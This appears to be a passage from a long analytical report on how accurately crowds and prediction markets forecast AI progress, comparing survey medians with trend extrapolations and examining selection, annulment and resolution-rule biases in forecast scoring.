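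As in the earlier example with 20 companies, the Brier score makes forecasts in these markets look more accurate than they were. On 3 January 2025, the prices were 83% for Google, 13% for OpenAI, 2% each for Anthropic and "Other", 1% for xAI and less than 1% for Meta. A Google win would give a mean score of about 0.008 across the six contracts. An OpenAI win would give 0.24, still slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every contract, even though traders had put 83% on the wrong company. The November market also included five unused contracts for "Company A" to "Company E", and pricing those at zero cuts the average score by a third.

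## Do crowds beat a simple extrapolation of the trend?

There is no good evidence that crowds beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. No prediction platform seems to have published a comparison of the two for its AI questions. The closest substitute is a survey in which 421 volunteers forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change on all five benchmarks, but compared with trend extrapolations, they were better in some cases and worse in others. For company revenue, extrapolating a simple growth trend would have been much more accurate.

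### Four naive baselines

A naive baseline is a forecast made by a fixed rule, without judgement. Economists were already grading forecasters against such rules in the 1960s. Zarnowitz (1967) wrote in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance* that an average error only measures how far forecasts are from perfect, which nobody can achieve, so a realistic standard must also allow for how hard the variable is to forecast.

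Four rules cover most numerical questions about AI. In these rules, y₀ is the latest value and t is the number of years until the question resolves.

- No change: y₀
- Straight line: y₀ + g × t, where g is the recent gain per year
- Constant percentage growth: y₀ × rᵗ, where r is the recent growth factor per year
- Log-odds line: ln(y₀ / (1 − y₀)) + k × t, converted back to a percentage, where k is the recent gain in log-odds per year

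The log-odds line suits benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%, because equal steps in log-odds become smaller in percentage points as scores approach that limit. If the best score rises from 50% to 73% in one year, the line gives 88% a year later and 95% the year after that.

OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The best score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. A year later it was 72.6%. These are the forecasts that each rule gives from the first two scores:

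| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Score | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 48.1 |
| Straight line | 42.9% | 29.7 |
| Log-odds line | 53.5% | 19.1 |
| Constant percentage growth | 69.4% | 3.2 |
| Survey median | 60% | 12.6 |

Constant growth came closest, but it would have taken the score past 100% by May 2026, so few people would have chosen it beforehand. A trend based on two data points is sensitive to each one. If a model had already reached 24.5% at the end of October 2024, the log-odds line would have given 70% and easily beaten the crowd. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

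A fair baseline uses only data that forecasters could have had on the day they answered. The analyst also has to choose the extrapolation rule without looking at the result, because some curve will always pass close to it.

Each rule produces a single number, while crowds often give a distribution. The CRPS of a single number is its distance from the result, but its log score is minus infinity unless it is exactly right. To score a rule properly, the analyst collects its past errors and spreads probability around the new forecast by a similar amount. Suppose a rule predicts 87%, its past errors were typically 9.5 points, and the result is 80.9%. The single number has a CRPS of 0.061. A bell curve centred on 87% with a standard deviation of 9.5 points has a better score, 0.037, because it also puts probability on results near 80.9%. About 9% of that curve lies above 100%, which is a reason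 to draw it on the log-odds scale instead.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents found it through X or the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were self-selected and expected unusually fast AI progress, so users of Metaculus or Manifold might have answered differently.

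The crowd's forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 represents a strong expert solution, and scores can go higher.

| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
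| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

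Public concern was the only one of the seven on which a forecast of "no change" was more accurate than the crowd. Respondents expected concern to more than quadruple, and Epoch AI suspects that many of them just picked a round number.

On average, 77% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, which suggests their uncertainty was about right. But only 111 to 149 people per question gave a valid interval, and they were all predicting the same seven outcomes. One unexpected jump in revenue made nearly half of them wrong.

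The almost perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was 40%. The final score also came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower results than OpenAI's. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7%, for instance.

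Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the dangers its models pose:

| Risk area | Increase in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
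| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | None |

The mean of the three scores is 0.258, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. A forecast of "no change" would have been wrong all three times. The second result is debatable because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to close that question without an answer. If they had, the crowd's mean score would have been 0.141.

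### SWE-bench Verified

Whether the crowd beat "no change" on SWE-bench Verified depends on how one measures the error.

| | Score | Error, percentage points | Problems left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 88% | 7.1 | 12.0% |
| No change after o3 | 71.7% | 9.2 | 28.3% |
| Outcome | 80.9% | | 19.1% |

The crowd's forecast was closer than "no change" by 2.1 percentage points. In log-odds, "no change" was slightly closer, with an error of 0.51 compared with the crowd's 0.55, because the actual share of unsolved problems was 1.6 times what the crowd expected, while "no change" overstated the share by a factor of 1.5 (last column).

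However, 71.7% may be too high a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues say that o3 had five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey's rules allowed only one. The best eligible score at the end of December 2024 was about 62%. A "no change" forecast from that score misses by 18.9 points, and the crowd beats it on both scales.

A properly fitted trend is harder to beat. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives trend forecasts for January 2026 on three of the survey's benchmarks. The paper first fits a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, taken from a leaderboard based on users' votes. It then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score. That curve is straight on the log-odds scale, so the two steps together amount to a straight line over time on that scale.

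| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | Trend, by 1 point |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | Trend, by 4 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Crowd, by 0.37 |

The trend forecasts had a small timing advantage because they appeared after the survey closed, but they were at a disadvantage on RE-Bench, where the available scores came from testers who had made little effort to get the best out of each model.

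On RE-Bench, the accuracy of an extrapolation depends on which trend is extended. The record rose from 0.39 to 0.61 between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June and October 2024. A straight line through those two scores reaches 1.38 by the end of 2025, which was 0.25 too high. The other extrapolation was 0.40 too low. The crowd's forecast fell between the two and was almost exactly right.

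Pimpale and colleagues checked their method on older data before using it. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted the trend to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. This kept later results out of each forecast. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when the researchers predicted scores directly from release dates. Some test periods lasted only two months, though, so errors in forecasts a year ahead are probably larger.

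### Company revenue

The crowd's largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting value, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

| Forecast | Calculation | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
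| Survey median | | $16.0 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Tripling of the figure in the survey | 3 × 4.7 | $14.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Tripling of the corrected figure | 3 × 6.4 | $19.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Outcome | | $30.4 billion | |

Tripling beats the crowd only when it starts from the corrected value, which respondents didn't have. It does slightly worse than the crowd when it starts from the value they saw. The third row therefore helps explain the crowd's error, but it isn't a fair baseline.

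The outcome was 1.9 times the crowd's forecast, and the survey's outdated starting value and the crowd's underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the gap. The true starting value was 1.36 times the one in the survey. Revenue then grew by a factor of about 4.8, which is 1.40 times the factor of 3.4 implied by the crowd's median, and multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives 1.9.

A better baseline was available at the time. The survey's background notes listed OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. The end of 2025 was two more periods of eight months away:

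3.6 × 2.25² ≈ $18.2 billion

The notes also listed Anthropic at $0.1 billion in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Another year of growth at that rate gives $6.3 billion. With xAI left at $0.1 billion, the total is $24.6 billion, which misses by $5.8 billion, less than half the crowd's error. OpenAI's growth alone was 3.4 times a year, the same factor as in the crowd's median. Respondents seem to have estimated the growth rate reasonably well but applied it to an August figure as if it were from December.

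This baseline can be inaccurate if the dates are badly chosen. A trend through only OpenAI's June and August 2024 figures, $3.4 billion and $3.6 billion, would have put the company at just $5.7 billion by the end of 2025.

More specialised forecasters also found revenue hard to predict. Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted $17 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, did better, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone. The actual figure was about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

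An outdated starting value also explains part of the miss on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72% instead of 62%, and their error 10 points instead of 20.

### Other tests against a trend

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

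That is the most direct test so far, but it covers 38 questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices, and the institute's summary gives no separate result for AI. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks changed fast in the same years, so a forecast of "no change" would have been easy to beat on them.

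In one comparison, the median Metaculus and Hypermind forecasts from summer 2022 for the MATH benchmark were both much closer to the result than the 85% that Steinhardt got by extending the recent trend. A sudden jump had just made that trend much steeper.

Judgement can also be less accurate than assuming no change. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

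### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its subjects, which include benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The answers depend on where things stand at the end of December, so there are no final scores yet. Manifold has markets on some of the same questions, and these can at least be compared with the trend.

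The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. In January the record score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending that trend in a straight line gives 169.5 for the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 169. The prices in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 172 in March and 174 in April. These traders expected faster progress than the trend, but there were fewer than 30 of them and they had seen more of the year than Cotra had.

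METR's time horizons for software tasks have also grown faster than the trend. In January, models could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, but by early March even that seemed clearly too low to her.

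The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the stricter version, which requires 80% success. Starting from April's record of 1.5 hours, different doubling times imply these values for the end of the year:

| Doubling time | Implied record |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 125 days | 6.2 hours |

The slower rate is roughly the long-run trend and closely matches the medians from experts and superforecasters. A reader fitted the faster rate to models up to Claude Opus 4.6 in a comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026). Traders on Manifold were nearer to the faster rate. In March, prices in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months. METR's May result was already close to the level the slower trend would reach in December, so the panel would probably have done better by extrapolating recent growth.

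### When should judgement add value?

Extrapolation assumes that progress will continue as before, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as Sarma and colleagues point out. People can improve on it when they know why the trend is about to change.

A score ceiling is the most predictable reason. Some benchmark problems have faulty answers or tests, which keeps even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If no model can solve those, a score of 88% means solving 93% to 98% of the rest, which is a demanding forecast for one year. An ordinary log-odds line levels off at 100%, so it doesn't account for this, but a forecaster can replace 100% with a lower limit. People don't always take the ceiling into account. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for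 its seven tasks.

Another remedy is to extrapolate a score that combines many benchmarks, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. Each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, but a combined score can keep rising after models reach the top score on the easier ones. The paper warns that its trend still leaves out the causes of progress, and that progress could slow down, or speed up if AI begins to help with research.

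The effect of a new method is harder to predict. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but too high for SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, forecasters who knew about o3 were right that the old trend no longer applied, and their median was much closer to the result than the median from before o3 was announced. But they also overestimated how much the new method would achieve in its first year.

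## Which questions enter the record, and which drop out?

Published scores cover only questions that someone chose to ask and later resolved, and both steps can distort the scores. Scores mislead most when they count events that have already happened but leave out events that people are still waiting for, which makes forecasts look too low. Annulments probably matter less, because they usually remove fewer than one question in ten. No platform seems to have published an annulment rate for AI questions alone.

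### What question writers choose

Most ideas for questions never reach forecasters. Metaculus receives many proposals and tries to approve just enough that each gets the attention it deserves, with AI among its priority topics. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, about one in nine, after checking for quality, ambiguity and duplicates. Expert forecasters still rejected a quarter of the 149 questions they rated, mostly for being trivial or uninteresting.

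Rejecting trivial questions makes a crowd's Brier score worse. Suppose a writer drafts 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A perfectly calibrated crowd can expect a score of 0.149 on all 100 questions, but 0.25 if the writer keeps only those with a 50% chance.

The mix of questions also affects which skills the score rewards. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare two forecasters on a mix of rare events and toss-ups. One predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups, and scores about 0.125. The other knows only the base rate for rare events but lowers its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better overall score of about 0.10.

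The writer of a benchmark question also has to choose a threshold. In an invented example, the record score is 70%, and one crowd makes a sound forecast for the end of the year, a bell curve centred on 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points. A second crowd underestimates progress and centres its curve on 75%. The table shows the probability each crowd gives to passing each of three thresholds, and its expected Brier score.

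| Threshold | Sound forecast | Expected Brier | Low forecast | Expected Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 84% | 0.13 | 65% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 27% | 0.30 |
| 95% | 3% | 0.03 | 1% | 0.03 |

A writer who wants an uncertain question will avoid the 95% threshold, which will worsen the crowds' scores. But the lower thresholds show that the second crowd expects too little progress, which the 95% threshold almost completely hides.

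Question writers also have little reason to ask about a benchmark that is nearly solved, since few people care whether a score of 96% becomes 97%. Dropping such benchmarks removes easy questions, which makes the crowd look less accurate. It can also make the crowd look more prone to underestimating progress. Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. Someone who extends the recent trend will tend to forecast too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. If writers stop asking before the slowdown, those overestimates never enter the record. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI questions.

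News also affects which questions get asked. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. AI companies announce many plans, so on a list of questions drawn from their announcements, a crowd that took the announcements at face value could look gullible.

The base rate can vary a lot between sets of questions, even on the same platform. In Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters, 20% of binary questions resolved yes in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in early 2026. A forecaster with no skill who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.16 in the first period and 0.22 in the second.

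The mix of topics also differs between platforms. Paleka and colleagues examined a large collection of questions in which science and technology made up 24% of those from Metaculus, 18% of those from Manifold, and less than 2% of those from Polymarket.

### Dillon's date questions

Dillon's 2021 sample from Metaculus included 41 questions that asked for a date, usually of an AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. Five of those six came before the 25th percentile, the date by which the crowd gave the event only a 25% chance. The crowd seems to have badly underestimated the speed of progress.

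But most of the questions were about the distant future, and only those whose events happened early could have resolved by 2021. If the crowd correctly spreads its probability evenly over the next 20 years on each of 100 questions, about ten of the events will happen in the first two years, all before the 25th percentile of the crowd's forecasts. Somebody who looked only at those ten would conclude that the crowd had expected events far too late, even though its forecasts were correct.

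Dillon therefore checked how likely the crowd had thought each of the 41 questions was to resolve by then. The expected numbers below follow from the limits of each band.

| Chance of resolving by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Had resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
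| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven is near the bottom of the expected range, so the crowd may have expected too much progress. The first row is weak evidence, because Dillon had only the quartiles and couldn't tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance. On the other 11 questions, the crowd expected at least 5.75 resolutions, and there were four.

This reversal is weak evidence, as Dillon recognised. Even if every probability was at the bottom of its band, four or fewer resolutions would happen by chance about 20% of the time, assuming the questions were independent. Comments on the site suggest that one of the unresolved questions in the top band perhaps should have resolved already. Counting it would raise the total to five, and five or fewer would happen by chance about 43% of the time. The 41 questions therefore can't show which way the crowd was wrong, but they remove most of the evidence that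 it was too cautious.

### Early resolution on yes-or-no questions

Binary questions with a deadline can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. If someone collects the resolved questions before the deadlines have passed, the sample will include the early yeses but not the questions that will later resolve no.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved binary Metaculus questions on all topics. Only 35 had deadlines after August 2024, when the data ended, but including them raised the frequency of yes resolutions at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

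That shift is small for the whole site, but it could be larger for AI if more AI questions have distant deadlines. It could also hide a crowd's tendency to expect too many events, because the extra yes resolutions would make its probabilities look more accurate. Metaculus scored all its resolved AI questions in 2023 without mentioning any adjustment for early resolution, although Lehmann reports that the site's public track record does adjust for it.

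Grouping forecasts by the time left until the question actually resolved creates a similar bias, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns. Grilo grouped forecasts this way when comparing AI with other topics at different horizons. Some of the poor scores on AI questions a year ahead may therefore come from forecasts that reasonably gave a low probability to events that then happened unexpectedly early.

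Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed. Paleka and colleagues recommend nearly the same rule for testing AI forecasters, which could otherwise guess the answer from the fact that a question has resolved early. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set allowed this kind of guess, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another test set, at least 10% did.

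The rule has a cost, because it leaves out the long-range questions that many readers care about most. Questions that ask for a date offer a way around this. The scorer can use the probability the crowd gave to the event happening by the scoring date:

- If the event happened on date t, the log score is ln f(t).
- If it hasn't happened by the scoring date s, the log score is ln(1 − F(s)).

Here f is the crowd's probability density and F(s) is the probability it gave to the event happening by date s. An event that hasn't happened still counts, and a crowd that was nearly certain it would have happened by now scores poorly.

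About 1,700 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced, according to a mid-2026 copy of the question on Metaculus. Together, they gave a 25% chance that the announcement would come before 11 November 2026. A scorer could check that forecast on that date without waiting for the question to resolve. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.06 if no such system had been announced by then and 0.56 if one had.

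Fan and colleagues used a version of this method for Polymarket's deadline ladders, and included ladders whose event never happened. They also propose measuring recall, the share of markets resolving yes that were priced at 50% or more beforehand. They propose it because 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets resolved no, which means a platform can look accurate while missing most of the events that happen.

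A week before the US strike on Iran in February 2026, 25 markets were open on whether it would happen by various dates. Prices were below 50% for all seven that resolved no, but above 50% for only eight of the 18 that resolved yes. Recall (here, eight of 18) is useful for judging warnings, but it is a poor test of bias because it leaves out every event that didn't happen. Even a sound forecast of 20% counts as a miss each time the event occurs.

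### Overdue questions

Some questions stay unresolved after their deadline because nobody has ruled on them. Around the time Dillon published his analysis, someone who had written many Metaculus AI questions told him that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added a note that this hadn't happened. His results came from 41 binary, 16 numeric and 7 date questions, so the overdue ones could have increased his sample by more than half.

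Metaculus says it will resolve every question, and users can alert the administrators to a late one. But a yes is usually easier to settle than a no. Somebody can show that an AI system passed a test by posting a link to the result, but establishing a no requires checking that no system passed it anywhere, which Bosse and colleagues found especially difficult for obscure events. Overdue questions therefore probably include a large share of noes. Leaving them out would make events seem more frequent than they were and forecasts seem too low, much as early resolution does.

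Manifold provides a small check on whether forecasts were worse on neglected questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* includes 299 resolved markets with the users' "please-resolve" tag. These markets had an early skill score of 0.173, almost the same as the 0.165 for AI markets. This suggests that slow resolution isn't a sign of poor forecasting, though markets that nobody ever resolved might be different.

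### Annulments and wrong resolutions

Annulment removes a question from the scores. For example, Metaculus annulled a question that asked when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. By then, 185 people had forecast it, and the crowd's forecast was August 2032.

These are the available annulment rates, all for questions on mixed topics. The figures for the first quarter of 2025 come from Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*.

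| Questions | Number | Annulled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, first quarter of 2025 | 424 | 15 | 3.5% |
| Metaculus questions for professional forecasters, second quarter of 2025 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Metaculus tournament, early 2026 | 327 | 30 | 9.2% |
| Metaculus, historical rate given by Bosse and colleagues | | | about 8% |
| Automated questions, checked by hand | 100 | 3 | 3% |

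The dropout rate seems to depend on how carefully people prepare the questions. In the early 2026 tournament, a team of professional forecasters answered 100 of the 327 questions. Only one of those dropped out, compared with 29 of the other 227. Metaculus chose the 100 largely at random, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries. Staff may have checked the professionals' questions more thoroughly, but Metaculus doesn't explain the difference.

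Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system writes clear questions more reliably than Metaculus does. In their sample, 3% of the system's questions needed annulment, which their statistical method adjusts to an estimated rate of 3.9%. But the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate of about 8%, a figure they give without a source. The Metaculus rate may include conditional questions, which Metaculus annuls automatically when the condition is false.

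The comparison is also less informative about AI because the automated questions all resolved within about three months, and none of their 12 topic groups was about AI. Metaculus warns that clear questions about the more distant future are harder to write. In the hand-checked sample, two of the three annulments occurred because the named source didn't publish the required data, and the third because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Long-running AI questions also depend on outside sources, such as leaderboards and company reports, which can change or disappear.

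Annulment can also favour one answer. Metaculus describes questions that have no clear way to resolve no, so they can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled. Scoring only those that resolved yes would make every forecast below 100% look too low. Metaculus says such questions also give forecasters bad incentives, since they can safely forecast yes.

Other questions get the wrong answer. In the hand-checked sample, the automated system made four errors in 100 questions. It failed to annul two questions, resolved one as yes instead of no, and resolved another as no instead of yes. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. These figures apply to the automated system, not to Metaculus's administrators, who can correct a resolution if they discover a mistake.

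Formal disputes are rare on Polymarket. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through Polymarket's usual process. But a dispute doesn't prove that the proposed outcome was wrong, and some wrong outcomes may go undisputed.

Even a few wrong answers can noticeably worsen the scores of confident forecasts. If a share e of the answers is reversed at random, a calibrated forecast of p has its expected Brier score raised by:

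e × (1 − 2p)²

If 2% of answers are reversed, the expected Brier score of a 50% forecast stays the same, while that of a 5% forecast rises from 0.048 to 0.064, which is about a third worse. The log score is more sensitive to these errors. Paleka and colleagues show that forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when they believe them.

### How missing questions change a score

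In an invented example, ten AI questions are due to resolve by the end of the year. Six resolve on time, two are annulled and two are overdue. The events in the overdue questions clearly didn't happen, but nobody has recorded the answers.

| Questions | Forecast | Answer | Brier score each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 resolved | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 resolved | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 2 overdue | 70% | No, but not recorded | 0.49 |
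| 2 annulled | 60% | Unknown | 0.16 if yes, 0.36 if no |

The published score covers only the first six questions:

(4 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.09) / 6 = 0.057

Adding the overdue questions nearly triples the score, to 0.165, and lowers the skill score from 0.75 to 0.34. If the annulled questions also had answers, the score for all ten questions would be between 0.164 and 0.204.

Leaving out overdue events can also make the crowd look less accurate than it was. If the crowd had given the two overdue events only a 10% chance, including them would have improved the score from 0.057 to 0.045. A scorer can't know which way the error goes without looking at the missing forecasts.

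At the usual rates, annulments alone probably wouldn't change how accurate Metaculus's AI forecasts look. Its 64 binary AI questions had a Brier score of 0.207. Suppose another five or six questions, 8% of the total, had been annulled, and the crowd had forecast 30% on each. Including them would make the score about 0.198 if every missing answer was no and 0.230 if every one was yes. If 40 questions were missing instead, the score could be anywhere from 0.16, which is fairly good, to 0.32, which is worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

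A small sample is more sensitive to which questions are included. In the AI Digest survey, dropping one of the three scored questions about OpenAI's risk ratings would have nearly halved the crowd's mean score.

### What to fix before scoring

A scorer who makes these choices after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick the ones that support a favoured conclusion. The scorer needs to settle three of these choices in advance.

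- **The question list.** It should include every question in the chosen categories that was open on a given date and due before the scoring date, whether or not it has resolved. The dispute over Metaculus's AI record showed how much the choice of categories can matter.
- **The snapshot.** It should be a calendar date or a fixed number of days after opening. A fraction of the question's life is safe only if the scorer uses the original closing date, because Metaculus may move that date when a question resolves early.
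- **The missing answers.** The scorer should count the overdue and annulled questions and publish their forecasts. Overdue questions often have an answer that somebody can look up. For annulled ones, the scorer can report the best and worst possible scores, as in the example with ten questions.

Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters already meet much of this standard. In early 2026, each question was open to the AI systems for an hour and a half, scores were based on the forecasts standing when it closed, and the published results include how many questions were annulled. A similar list of questions about AI, with the human crowd's forecasts saved on a fixed date, would avoid most of the problems in the older data.

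## What if the resolution rule and the event differ?

A score measures how well people forecast the official ruling. The ruling follows the question's written rule, which can be narrower than the headline. A 30% forecast that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 has a Brier score of 0.09 under the rule that two real-money markets used, but 0.49 if any gold-level score counts.

### Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad contract

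The contract was to resolve yes if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025. Confirmation from either of its two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, would be enough. In July, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-level scores.

The contract almost certainly settled as no anyway. In the last trades that Struct lists, Yes shares cost 0.1 cents, and one trader paid $99.90 for 100 No shares to earn 10 cents. In all, 929 people had traded about $1 million. The trading data don't show whether anyone disputed the outcome.

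The IMO Grand Challenge is a proposal for testing AI at the Olympiad, and its draft rules ask for much more than a high score:

| Proposed condition | Did the 2025 models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Enough points for a gold medal | Yes |
| The same time limits as contestants | Yes |
| No internet access | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check | No |
| Open source, and public before the contest begins | No |

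In November 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the challenge "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in the forum thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024). He added that its main organiser had lost interest after deciding that proofs in ordinary language were the way forward. The challenge, one of Polymarket's two sources, was therefore unlikely to announce a winner, whatever happened at the Olympiad.

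The other source, the AIMO Prize, was active. It offers $5 million to the first model that performs at gold level in a competition it approves. Winners must share their work publicly, but Google and OpenAI had kept their models private.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two organisations. It traded at about 30 cents in spring 2025, when Manifold's market on any AI stood between 51% and 69%, but the two prices were for different events. If an award from either organisation requires a gold-level performance, then:

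P(award) = P(gold-level score) × P(award, given a gold-level score)

The contract was worth 30 cents to a trader who gave a 60% chance of a gold-level score and a 50% chance that one of the organisations would then recognise it. It was worth the same to a trader who gave a 30% chance of the score and considered recognition certain, so the price alone can't show which of them set it.

By contrast, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI "win Gold" in the competition, and its creator resolved the mathematics answer to yes in July. The two questions have almost the same headline but appear to have opposite recorded answers.

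### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a new contract in November 2025 with the same two sources. It runs to 31 December 2026. These are some of its prices:

| Date | Price of yes | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 78% | 0.608 | 0.048 |
| June 2026 | 82% | 0.672 | 0.032 |
| After the July Olympiad | 15% to 22% | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

The price fell by about 60 points even though AI had done better than ever. Dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Traders in June were right about what AI would do, but they will score badly if the contract settles as no.

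Most likely, people bought Yes because of the headline, then read the rule more closely when the perfect scores didn't settle the contract. The small number of traders is only a partial excuse. In April, Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* flagged both the thin trading and the ambiguous resolution. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume in June. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* is the source for the low price after the contest, when total volume was still only $10,014.

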